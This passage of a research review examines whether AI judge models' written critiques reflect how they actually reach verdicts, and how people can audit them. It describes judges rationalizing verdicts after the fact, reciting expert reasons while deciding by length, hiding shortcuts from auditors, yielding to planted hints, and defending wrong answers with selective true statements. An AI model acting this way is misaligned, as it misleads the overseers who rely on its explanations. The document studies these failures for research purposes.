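During training, the two judges' rewards for correct verdicts rose almost identically while their reasons diverged. According to the researchers, careful checking takes more effort but does little to raise an outcome-only reward, so the judge drifts towards easier cues that work nearly as well. This matches the incentive calculated above for a strong shortcut.

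Training also changed the kinds of flaw in the reasons. DeepSeek-R1 checked each reason for seven flaws, including one-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other. One-sided praise appeared in 18% of reasons before training, 62% after outcome-only training, and 0.05% after training with the multiplied reward. Binghai Wang and colleagues suggest that the outcome-only judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. That would be post-hoc rationalization, but a count of one-sided reasons can't show when the judge settled on its verdict.

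### A less favourable retest

*EnGRICH*, which proposes a rival method, compared both process rewards with outcome-only training on the same 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two base models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency reward | 65.9% | 66.6% |
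| Process reward with MetaRM | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Neither of the earlier rewards clearly helped. Policies trained with these judges also scored similarly, between 18.9 and 19.7 on Arena Hard v2. The comparison has weaknesses. The rationale consistency reward could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, so it matched outcome-only training with a fifth of the data. The models were also small, and researchers have an interest in their own method winning. Still, the gains in the two original papers may depend on larger models, or on models that reason at length before judging.

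*EnGRICH* itself trains one model to write, for each pair, a list of key points that a good critique should cover, and another to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m, u and e points in those categories, the process reward is:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A false statement lowers q more than an omission does. With three points matched and two missing, q is 0.75, and with three matched, one missing and one incorrect, it is 0.67. When every verdict in a group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the judge learns nothing from them. The method then shows the judge which points one failed critique missed, hides the correct verdict and has it try again.

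The process reward had a clearer effect on critiques than the earlier rewards had on accuracy. Removing it from *EnGRICH* on the Gemma model raised the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques from 17% to 26%.

### Rewarding critiques without human reasons

Most process rewards still depend on an expert's explanation. In *R-Align* (2026), for instance, a second model reads the expert's reasons and rejects the judge's rationale if it misses the decisive errors, invents reasons or conflicts with the expert's logic. Sun and colleagues object that a rationale can be valid even if it differs from the expert's, and can resemble the expert's while relying on unsupported claims. Their method scores a rationale on soundness, coverage and support for the verdict, and needs no reference explanation.

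It also uses comparisons that provide no training signal when only outcomes are rewarded. When all eight judgments sampled for a pair reached the correct verdict, the judge was trained to prefer the best-supported rationale to the worst-supported one. Adding about 3,000 such examples to outcome-only training raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench, and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. The judge's agreement with human reasons also rose, from 0.22 to 0.26 on a measure like Binghai Wang and colleagues', although it had never trained on those reasons. This suggests that a process reward can do more than teach a judge to copy experts.

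Checking only that a rationale fits its verdict is too weak a test. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judges in several languages, people read the rationales behind judges' wrong verdicts and said which verdict each one implied. They identified the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. Judges evidently argue well for their verdicts, whether right or wrong. Sun and colleagues' soundness and coverage scores guard against being misled by well-argued wrong verdicts.

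### Reciting the right reasons

Both Wang teams measure whether a judge gives the reasons a human gave. A judge could learn to give those reasons and still base its verdict on something else. The seasons judge that picks Response A for its length but cites the expert's reason would earn the full reward under both schemes.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues' own notation makes the gap visible. They write the probability of a critique c and a verdict l, given a question x and responses A and B, as a product:

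P(c, l | x, A, B) = P(c | x, A, B) × P(l | x, A, B, c)

In their account, outcome-only training supervises the second factor and a process reward supervises both. But the second factor is also conditioned on the responses, so a judge can make it large while ignoring the critique c. Rewarding each factor therefore doesn't reward the link between them. Other training methods target that link directly.

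When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons and not for its verdict, it gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. It had learned to write the reasons experts would give, but not to reach verdicts that matched them. Restoring the outcome reward made the verdicts correct again, but this doesn't show that they now followed from the reasons.

A process reward could even make critiques less faithful. Suppose outcome-only training leads a judge to rely on surface cues, as Binghai Wang and colleagues believe. If the judge then writes "Response B is more detailed", it may be describing its decision accurately, but the process reward penalizes the sentence because no expert wrote it. The judge can earn the same reward by changing how it decides or by changing only what it writes. If it changes only what it writes, its critiques would improve on every measure in this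 section, but an auditor would lose the one visible sign that it relies on surface cues.

A judge that had learned only to recite should not have improved its verdicts on RM-Bench and JudgeBench by 2 to 9 points, so something about how it decides probably changed. But *EnGRICH* retested these rewards and found no such gains, and a judge can become more accurate on average while still deciding many individual cases by length.

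### An experiment to tell the difference

To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the expert's reason and the suspected shortcut independently. They could write four versions of the seasons pair, varying which response contains the error about distance and which is longer. The table shows the verdicts of two judges, one that decides based on the error and one that decides based on length but has learned to recite expert reasons.

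| Response with the error | Longer response | Verdict if the error decides | Verdict if length decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | A | A |
| A | B | B | B |
| B | B | A | B |
| A | A | B | A |

When the longer response is also the correct one, both judges give the same verdict and can write the same true critique. They differ only when the longer response contains the error. In that case, the judge that prefers longer responses must overlook the error, play it down or invent a fault in the shorter response.

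Over many such pairs, with several verdicts for each version, the experimenter can calculate two effects:

effect of the error = P(A wins | error in B) − P(A wins | error in A)

effect of length = P(A wins | A longer) − P(A wins | B longer)

The experimenter would average each effect over the other factor and calculate both for an outcome-only judge and for one trained with a process reward from the same starting point. Suppose the outcome-only judge has an error effect of 0.3 and a length effect of 0.5. If the process reward raises rationale consistency from 0.21 to 0.37 and moves the effects to 0.6 and 0.2, the judge has learned to base its verdicts more on errors and less on length. If rationale consistency rises by the same amount but the effects don't change, the judge has only learned to write more consistent rationales.

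Even if a judge has a large error effect, its verdict might not depend on its critique, because the judge could detect the error directly from the response. An edit test on the complaint about distance would check this. A judge that passes the test for length could still be biased towards a confident tone, so the experimenter would have to repeat the design for each plausible shortcut.

Sun and colleagues ran part of this experiment. They edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to add or remove an important fault, then checked whether the rationale changed to match. Their training raised the share of rationales that did from 64.5% to 88.9% for a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 87.2% to 93.4% for one based on Qwen3-8B. These rationales follow the responses closely, but a skilled reciter's would too, because it also has to read the responses to find something an expert would say. Sun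 and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the rationales reflect how the judge decides. Recording whether the verdicts changed along with the rationales, and varying length in the same pairs, would have largely answered that question.

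## Can a judge be built so that its verdict depends on its critique?

A process reward can improve a judge's critiques without making its verdicts depend on them, because the judge still sees both responses and can base its verdict on those. To create that dependence, developers can use a fixed rule to calculate the score from the faults listed in the critique, have a separate reader give the verdict from the critique without seeing the responses, or reward the judge during training when its verdict depends on its critique. None of these designs stops a judge from writing a critique to suit a verdict it was already likely to give.

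Some developers deliberately build judges that reach a verdict without writing a critique. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter that decides whether a message is harmful by feeding internal vectors back into the model instead of writing out its reasons. The filter ran 12.6 to 15.7 times as fast as a comparable filter that wrote its reasons first, and it was slightly more accurate. If an auditor asks for an explanation, a smaller model writes one from those vectors and the conversation. This happens after the decision, so the explanation can't have influenced it. A language model rated up to 88% of the explanations acceptable, but that rating measures how plausible they are, not how faithful they are to the decision.

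### Adding up the listed errors

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TIGERScore*, trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to list the errors in a text. For each error, the model gives its location, an explanation with a suggested fix, and a penalty between −5 and −0.5. The score is the sum of the penalties, so a text with no listed errors scores 0. In the seasons example, the list for Response B might be:

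| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Wrongly says that distance from the Sun causes the seasons | −4 |
| Never mentions the tilt of the Earth's axis | −2 |
| Doesn't say in which month the Earth is closest | −0.5 |
| Score | −6.5 |

The score is calculated from the list of errors, so deleting the first error always raises it to −2.5. In the edit test of Terentowicz and colleagues, by contrast, many scores stayed the same after large changes to the list.

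But the arithmetic uses only the penalties. If an experimenter replaced the first explanation with "slightly informal tone" but kept the −4, the score would still be −6.5. The rule therefore guarantees that the score depends on the penalties, but not that each penalty depends on the explanation beside it.

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model with a similar gap. The model checks an answer sentence by sentence. For each sentence, it decides whether the supporting documents back it, writes short reasoning, and labels the sentence correct or incorrect. ("Faithfulness" in the title means agreement with the documents.) The researchers then score the answer by its share of incorrect sentences. This score follows from the labels, but each label is itself a verdict that may or may not depend on the reasoning before it. A version trained without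 the reasoning step was only slightly worse at finding incorrect sentences (F1 score of 0.324, compared with 0.338).

The judge can also choose its list of penalties to produce a particular total. Suppose it is biased towards long answers and compares a long answer containing one serious mistake (−4) with a short answer that is entirely correct. It could penalise the short answer for lacking detail (−2), giving no example (−1.5) and ending abruptly (−1), for a total of −4.5, so the long answer wins by half a point. The arithmetic is correct, and deleting any of the three penalties would reverse the verdict, but the judge listed them because of its bias towards length.

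When the score is a sum of penalties for listed errors, fabricated errors also count in full, whereas a judge that sets its own score can discount a mistaken complaint without saying so. Human reviewers found 64% of TIGERScore's error explanations reasonable, so about a third of the listed errors had a faulty explanation and still lowered the score. Jiang and colleagues also tested the larger model on reference answers, which should contain no errors. It gave a perfect score to 49% of them on average and to only 25% of the mathematics solutions.

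*VERDICT*, a system described in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), applies a stricter rule to a different task, deciding whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical conditions. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, then derives the decision and finds the smallest set of conditions whose change would reverse it. For instance, if a trial accepts only stage IV cancer, an ineligible patient would become eligible on reaching that stage. Changing these conditions in the logical version always reverses the decision. However, the language model may misread the record, in which case the solver correctly derives a decision from false conditions.

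This system was more accurate than the ones that let a language model decide, so a fixed rule doesn't always reduce accuracy. But clinical trials already have written eligibility rules, whereas a developer who wants to score essays or advice has to invent the rule.

### What the sum costs in agreement with people

Terentowicz and colleagues say that computing the final score as a sum makes TIGERScore fully faithful to that score but lowers its agreement with human judgments. The figures in Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025), *OpeNLGauge*, seem to support this. On the QAGS news summaries, TIGERScore's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.504, compared with 0.659 for Nemotron, which lists errors and then states its own score, and 0.689 for an average over five such judges.

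TIGERScore is also based on an older model, Llama 2, and has at most 13 billion parameters, while Nemotron has 70 billion. A newer 8-billion-parameter Llama model that stated its own score reached 0.236, far below TIGERScore. The sum may account for some of the gap between TIGERScore and Nemotron, but these numbers don't show how much.

In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, the larger TIGERScore model's scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with the reference ratings over seven tasks, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4. TIGERScore beat GPT-4 on summarization, translation, describing data in words and story generation, but was far behind on mathematics (0.22 against 0.47). Some of the reference ratings came from GPT-4 instead of people. This may have favoured both GPT-4 and TIGERScore, which was trained on examples written by GPT-4.

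Jiang and colleagues identify a reason why summing could reduce agreement. Long texts often contain several separate errors, while a short text may be completely wrong because of one. A useful long answer with seven minor errors at −1 each would score −7, while an entirely wrong short answer could score no lower than −5 if the judge listed a single error. A person giving one overall rating would probably reverse that order.

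A fairer test of how much is lost by using a fixed formula would keep the judge and the criteria the same and change only whether the judge or the formula combines the criteria into a score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A language model wrote a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and GPT-4o mini served as the judge. In one condition, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula calculated the weighted share that the response satisfied. In the other, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. Policies trained on the single rating did better overall. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed sums are easier to interpret but "can be brittle", and they leave the choice to developers. They measured how good the trained policies were, not how well the two kinds of score agreed with people.

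*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can make up for failing a critical criterion by satisfying easy ones, which is one source of brittleness. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, so a response that fails an essential criterion can recover the whole loss by satisfying one additional important criterion and one additional optional one. A developer can prevent some of this by grouping criteria so that a response earns credit only if it satisfies every criterion in the group.

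The weights can also mislead an auditor when a judge gives each criterion a continuous score derived from token probabilities. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that the score gap between satisfying and failing a criterion can then differ across criteria. If satisfying one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and satisfying another raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much, even though both have the same weight.

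Refining the formula that combines a judge's marks into a score may not help much. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared several such formulas, using the same criteria and marks for each. None was consistently more accurate, and one weighting scheme gained only 0.27 percentage points. The paper didn't test letting the judge set the score itself, so it doesn't measure what a developer gives up by using a formula.

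### A reader who sees only the critique

In the second design, one model reads the responses and writes a critique, and another gives the verdict from the critique without seeing the responses, so the verdict has to depend on the critique. Proof-Before-Preference works on a similar principle, but it only instructs the judge to use its notes, and the judge can still see the responses.

Researchers can also keep the judge's own verdict and use a reader only as a test. They give the reader the critique and check whether it reaches the same verdict. If it doesn't, the critique leaves out something the verdict needs. Matching verdicts show that the critique is sufficient, but the judge may still not have used it. For example, the judge that picks Response A for its length but writes about the tilt would pass this test.

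A critique that simply names the winner passes both kinds of check without giving any reasons. These two invented critiques of the seasons pair show why the experimenter has to remove the announcement first:

| Critique | Reader's verdict | Reader's verdict without the last sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "B blames distance from the Sun. A correctly explains the tilt. A is better." | A | A |
| "Both answers are clear and relevant. A is better." | A | A guess |

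Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured sufficiency in this way for models that solve puzzles. They deleted every appearance of the final answer from the model's reasoning, then asked a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, to answer twice, once from the puzzle and the reasoning and once from the reasoning alone. Their measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning, is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers, the measure fell on 17. On some tasks, the reasoning shrank to a vague plan from which the reader couldn't recover an answer.

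Applying this measure to judges requires some changes. Yu and colleagues mostly chose tasks with many possible answers, but a judge that compares two responses has only two possible verdicts. A reader that learned nothing from the critique and guessed would match its other answer about half the time, so a score of 0.5 on comparisons could mean that the critiques were useless. Deleting exact matches of the verdict isn't enough, because a phrase like "the stronger response" or the critique's tone can still reveal the winner.

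Yu and colleagues worried that a model trained on the measure would copy the puzzle into its reasoning, giving the reader everything it needed. They added a stricter version that also deletes restatements of the puzzle, and models trained on the original measure still improved on it. The equivalent for a judge would be a critique that copies out both responses, leaving the reader to do the judging. Deleting every quotation would prevent this, but a program needs the quotations to catch fabricated faults.

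A reader that sees the critique but not the responses can't catch such faults. If the critique says that Response A gives the tilt as 32 degrees, the reader has to accept it. This design removes the conflict between following a critique and resisting a false one, but only because the reader has no way to detect a false one. A program or another model would have to check the complaints before the reader sees them.

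A reader that also saw the responses could check the critique against them, but it might not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied judges that read the arguments of two other models, one proposing an answer and the other criticizing it. On abstract grid puzzles, in 89–100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong answer, it adopted the proposer's rule and worked through the proposer's examples without testing the rule on the grid that mattered. On another task, in 35–70% of such cases, the judge ran only the test cases that the debaters had supplied. So when a second model reads a judge's critique and agrees with the judge, it may be deferring to the critique rather than confirming the verdict.

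The reader's verdict also inherits any bias in what the first model writes, such as a tendency to criticize only the shorter response.

### Rewarding a verdict that depends on the text

The third design leaves the judge as it is and adds a reward for dependence. Yu and colleagues use a measure that they call Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Like Scalena and colleagues, they cut the model's reasoning short and make it answer, then compare the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full text. If t₁ to t_k are the first k tokens of a text with T tokens, q is the question and y is the model's answer, the formula is:

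p_k = P(y | q, t₁, …, t_k)

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the answer y and anything else. With m as the midpoint of p and r:

JS(p, r) = ½ [KL(p, m) + KL(r, m)]

KL(p, m) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

If a judge gives its verdict a probability of 0.5 after part of the critique and 0.95 after all of it, the midpoint is 0.725 and the two KL terms are about 0.113 and 0.172. Their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.14 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). If the judge was already at 0.93 after part of the critique, the divergence is only about 0.001, so the rest of the critique had almost no effect on the verdict.

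CIR averages these values over every cut, so it also depends on where in the text the change occurs. Suppose one complaint makes the probability jump from 0.5 to 0.95, and the experimenter cuts the critique at ten evenly spaced points. If the jump comes at the third cut, the two cuts before it contribute 0.14 each, and CIR is about 0.03. If the judge puts the same complaint near the end, so that the jump comes at the ninth cut, CIR is about 0.11, and the judge would receive four times the reward.

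### What outcome rewards did to dependence

When Yu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model for correct answers only, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On those tasks, the model's answer was practically fixed before it wrote any reasoning. To test whether the reasoning was needed, they trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and Sufficiency of Reasoning both ended low, this copy was about as accurate as the reasoning model. On the others, the reasoning model's accuracy was higher by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

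Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, and they tended to fall where it improved by less. A judge that compares two responses can get half its verdicts right by guessing, so outcome-only training can't improve its accuracy by more than 50 points unless it starts worse than chance. If judges behave like these puzzle solvers, outcome-only training will usually make their verdicts depend less on their critiques.

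Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, they first trained the model to imitate a few worked solutions from a stronger model. With 64 examples, CIR later reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them. The other remedy was to add CIR to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + β × CIR

With β set to 1, CIR rose and accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding either CIR or Sufficiency of Reasoning generally improved the other.

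### Why cutting the text short can mislead

*CRoS* argues that a measure based on truncation confuses two effects, since cutting a text short both interrupts the reasoning and removes information. A model can earn the reward by making its text worse. If the text contains little useful information, the model's answer is close to a guess until the end, so cutting the text anywhere is likely to change the answer.

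The experimenters used different rewards to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on logic and game puzzles, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark which reasoning steps were informative.

| Reward added to the outcome reward | Average length in tokens | Informative steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 | 52% |
| CIR | 316 | 31% |
| CRoS | 1,762 | 54% |

The model trained with CIR explicitly derived its answer in 30% of its texts, compared with 74% for the one trained with CRoS. It was also less accurate on unfamiliar puzzles than the model with no added reward (34.2% against 41.8%). Yu and colleagues, however, found that a CIR reward produced more useful intermediate steps and didn't reduce accuracy. The studies used different models and tasks, and each research group was testing its own method, so CIR may not always shorten the text this much, although nothing in its formula prevents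 it.

The measure that *CRoS* proposes keeps every step of the reasoning and changes only their order. If s is the original text, s̃₁ to s̃_M are scrambled copies, and ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer, then:

F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(s̃ⱼ)

Each line of text counts as a step. The experimenters used two scrambled copies, keeping only orders that differed substantially from the original. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after the original text and 0.6 and 0.5 after the scrambled copies, F is −0.105 − (−0.602) ≈ 0.50. During training, the method ranks the correct responses to each question by F and gives high-ranked ones a bonus and low-ranked ones a penalty, while wrong responses get neither.

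The CRoS-trained model scored 46.8% on the unfamiliar puzzles, the highest of the methods tested. When a planted hint changed its answer, it acknowledged the hint 34.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% for outcome-only training and 10.7% for CIR. But it also followed hints more often, with a sycophancy rate of 0.218 averaged over four kinds of hint, compared with 0.139 after outcome-only training, and it declined unanswerable questions less often. If the sycophancy rate is the share of answers that a hint changed, then about 14% of the CRoS model's answers followed a hint without acknowledging it, compared with about 11% for the outcome-only model, despite the CRoS model's higher acknowledgment rate.

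The probabilities in F come from a copy of the model frozen before training. A high F shows that the order of the steps affects that copy's probabilities, but the trained model might use the text differently.

### Applying these rewards to judges

Yu and colleagues and *CRoS* both trained general reasoning models rather than judges, and their measures would behave differently on critiques. The steps of a mathematical derivation have to come in order, but many critiques are lists of separate points. "Response B blames distance from the Sun" and "Response A explains the tilt" support the same verdict in either order. Even a judge that relied entirely on such a list would score near zero on F, and training would push it towards critiques whose order matters, such as ones where each point refers to the one before. *CRoS* also leaves out texts of fewer than four lines, which would exclude many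 short critiques.

Scrambling can also move a sentence that announces the winner. Garcia found that small models tend to copy an answer from the last line, so moving the announcement away from the end could lower the verdict's probability even if the judge ignored its reasons. *CRoS* tested a related problem by inserting a sentence that revealed the answer at different points in the text. The *CRoS* score varied only between 0.07 and 0.12, while the score from a simpler truncation test varied between 0.25 and 0.68. To be safe, a developer could delete the announcement before measuring dependence.

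CIR has a different problem with two-way verdicts, because it can give a larger reward to a judge that starts out wrong. A judge whose probability for its eventual verdict rises from 0.5 to 0.95 receives 0.14 for each early cut, while one that starts at 0.05 and then reverses itself receives 0.49. Training could therefore teach a judge to begin with a bad guess and correct it. Position bias could produce the same pattern by accident, though averaging the probabilities over both orders would reduce this. Capping the reward at its value for an undecided judge would remove the incentive to start out wrong.

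## Can people use written critiques to audit reward decisions?

People may audit a judge to catch its wrong verdicts, to learn what caused a verdict, or to predict how the judge will decide new comparisons. A critique can help catch wrong verdicts and still be useless for finding causes or making predictions.

The judge in the seasons example prefers longer answers, but it truthfully writes that Response B attributes the seasons to distance from the Sun. An auditor can confirm this error and rightly approve the verdict. The auditor may then conclude that the judge penalizes factual errors and expect it to choose a short answer that correctly cites Earth's tilt over a long one that cites distance, but the judge will choose the long one.

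Each goal needs its own measure of success:

| Goal | How to tell whether the critique helped |
|---|---|
| Catch wrong verdicts | Auditors overturn more of the wrong verdicts without overturning more of the right ones |
| Learn the cause | Changing what the auditor names as the cause changes the verdict |
| Predict new verdicts | Auditors predict more of them correctly after reading critiques |

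Most of the experiments with people below measure how well they catch errors, and most concern AI advice in general, not judges' verdicts.

### Finding faults with a critic's help

Researchers used critiques to help people evaluate AI output before generative reward models existed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models on human examples to point out faults in short summaries. Labelers then listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries were written by the model, by people summarizing honestly, or by people who deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

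Labelers who saw critiques found about 50% more faults than labelers working alone. On the model's own summaries, they found at least one fault 78% of the time, compared with 54%, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

Some of the extra faults could have been false complaints that the labelers accepted too easily. To check, the people who had planted the flaws reviewed the other labelers' critiques. Labelers had found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The reviewers considered 71% of the critiques valid with help and 73% without. Labelers with help therefore wrote more valid critiques at about the same error rate, but they still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

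The critic in this experiment gave no verdict for its critiques to explain. Another part of the study is more relevant to what causes a verdict. Saunders and colleagues also trained the models to estimate the probability that a summary contained a flaw, which is similar to a judge's score. They compared choosing between two summaries by this probability with choosing by people's ratings of how severe the model's criticisms were. Choosing by probability gave better summaries, and this advantage didn't shrink as the models grew. Results on artificial tasks such as addition were mixed.

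They take this as a sign that models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out. For example, they suggest that a model might recognize a labeler's writing style and predict that this labeler makes more mistakes. A judge that lowered a score for that reason would have no fault to name, so an auditor reading its critique would find either no complaint or an unrelated one.

### Overruling an AI and leaving it alone

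An auditor has to overturn wrong verdicts and keep right ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities in university students who received AI advice on puzzles and logic questions, so these results aren't about judges.

In one experiment, 80 participants each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The experimenters chose six questions that the AI, ChatGPT-5, got right and four that it got wrong. Agreement is how often participants chose the AI's answer when it was correct. Recovery is how often they chose the correct answer when the AI's was wrong.

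| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations improved both agreement and recovery, and only participants who saw them did better than the AI's 60%. Those participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

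A second experiment tested 100 participants on visual puzzles in which the solver picks the missing panel from eight choices. Participants who saw explanations from a language model agreed with 84.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities instead agreed with 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. With 20 people in each group, the differences weren't statistically significant.

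A smaller experiment with 27 participants separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed after they saw the answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 without improving their accuracy.

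Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations work better for the LSAT because both the questions and the explanations are in words. If so, critiques may help people audit judges, because auditors mostly compare a written critique with written responses. But the experiments also used different AI models, which could account for part of the difference.

These rates determine whether it is worth letting people overrule a judge at all. If p is the judge's accuracy, a is the auditors' agreement and r is their recovery, then:

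accuracy after review = p · a + (1 − p) · r

This is higher than p only if:

p < r / (r + 1 − a)

The limit is 0.81 with the LSAT participants' rates for AI explanations and 0.51 with the puzzle participants' rates. If auditors behaved like the LSAT group, their review would lower a judge's accuracy from 90% to 85%, because they would overturn more right verdicts than wrong ones.

Real auditors might do better. They would probably overrule a judge less often if they knew it was accurate. An auditor who rejects a wrong preference between two responses is left with the right one, whereas a student who rejects the AI's answer to a puzzle can still pick another wrong one. Still, a developer who plans to replace verdicts after human review should first measure both rates on comparisons with known answers.

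### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, tested how much a good defence of a wrong answer affects people. For each of 500 multiple-choice commonsense questions, they chose a wrong option that seemed almost as good as the right one and told three commercial models to convince readers that it was "definitely correct". Crowd workers rated how convincing the option was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading a model's explanation.

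| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large enough to matter much. The ratings workers gave before seeing an explanation shouldn't depend on which model was about to write it, yet they differ by up to 0.78, which is more than any explanation raised them. Different workers may have used the scale differently, which makes comparisons between the models unreliable.

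The workers also gave GPT-4's explanations an average of 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, so the statements in an explanation can seem accurate even when the answer they support is wrong. Ajwani and colleagues had a language model look for persuasion techniques in GPT-4's explanations for these questions, and it found selective evidence in 79% of them.

Like the study of students, this one concerns AI answers in general. Its models were also told to persuade, which judges normally aren't. But a judge that writes its rationale after its verdict is in a similar position, because it has to justify an answer that is already fixed. It can do this using only true statements, by listing the losing response's faults and leaving out the same faults in the winner. An auditor who only checks whether each complaint is true will miss this, so auditors should also look for those faults in the winning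 response.

### Predicting a model's next answer

An explanation might help people predict a model's behaviour even if it doesn't describe how the model works. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question and the answer, which they were told came from a "robot". They then predicted how the robot would answer an altered version of the question, with and without seeing its explanation. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" The instructions told participants to predict the robot's answer, not give their own. The study used 50 questions with seven altered versions of each.

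Explanations made people's predictions more accurate. Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models and compared explanations that the answering model wrote before its answer with ones it wrote afterwards. Explanations written before the answer raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by 30.2 points, and those written afterwards raised it by 31.5 points. The stronger predictor gained 14.9 and 15.6 points, respectively.

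The explanations written after the answer were probably just as useful because they revealed what the model had learned. If a model's explanation for why a cheetah can't outrun a car is that cars go faster than 70 miles per hour, a reader can guess the model's answer about sports cars, regardless of how it reached its first answer.

Explanations might have raised the predictors' accuracy partly by leading them to guess. The predictors could apparently decline to answer, and each refusal probably counted as an error. This may be why the weaker predictor's accuracy on one kind of altered question was only 0.405 without explanations, which is worse than chance.

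The size of the gain also depended heavily on how the experimenters altered the questions. Similarly, the results of a test in which auditors read a judge's critique and then predict its verdict on a new pair would depend heavily on which pairs were used. Auditors who trusted the seasons judge's critique would predict correctly whenever the longer response was also the accurate one. They would be wrong only on pairs where the longer response contained the error, so the test has to include such pairs.

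### What reviewers think of judges' rationales

Zhang and Su (2026), in *DramaGrow*, asked people to assess the rationales of actual AI judges. The three judges, all based on GLM-5.2, scored AI-written Chinese dramas of five short episodes. One had no rubric, one had a prose rubric, and one had a structured rubric that required it to quote evidence and say where it appeared.

Five reviewers, three with professional experience related to drama, read the rationales for 32 pairs of drama excerpts or full dramas. An earlier panel of five people had disagreed on these pairs. The reviewers first said whether each rationale was reasonable and whether its evidence supported it. They then saw the earlier panel's reasons and checked which ones the rationale covered. The first three rows of the table count the cases in which at least three of the five reviewers said yes.

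| | No rubric | Rubric in prose | Structured rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 17 of 32 | 25 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| Supported by its evidence | 16 of 32 | 25 of 32 | 29 of 32 |
| Panel's reasons covered | 25 of 160 | 59 of 160 | 104 of 160 |
| Typical length in tokens | 1,223 | 3,166 | 3,428 |
| Accuracy on 114 other pairs | 55.3% | 55.8% | 53.8% |
| Same decision in all three runs on those pairs | 32.5% | 29.8% | 31.6% |

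The structured rubric made rationales much more acceptable to reviewers without making the verdicts more accurate. The rationales written with it were nearly three times as long as those written without a rubric and quoted much more evidence, so reviewers may have responded partly to the extra detail. Reviewers with a professional background were more accepting, calling 92.7% of the structured rationales reasonable, compared with 76.6% for other reviewers.

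Acceptability and accuracy can be compared only indirectly because they were measured on different pairs. The reviewers saw only disputed pairs, which have no agreed right answer, while accuracy was measured on the 114 others, where at least four of the five panel members had agreed. Accuracy is also low partly because Zhang and Su treated scores within 0.25 of each other as ties and counted ties as errors. Without that rule, both judges with rubrics reached about 72%.

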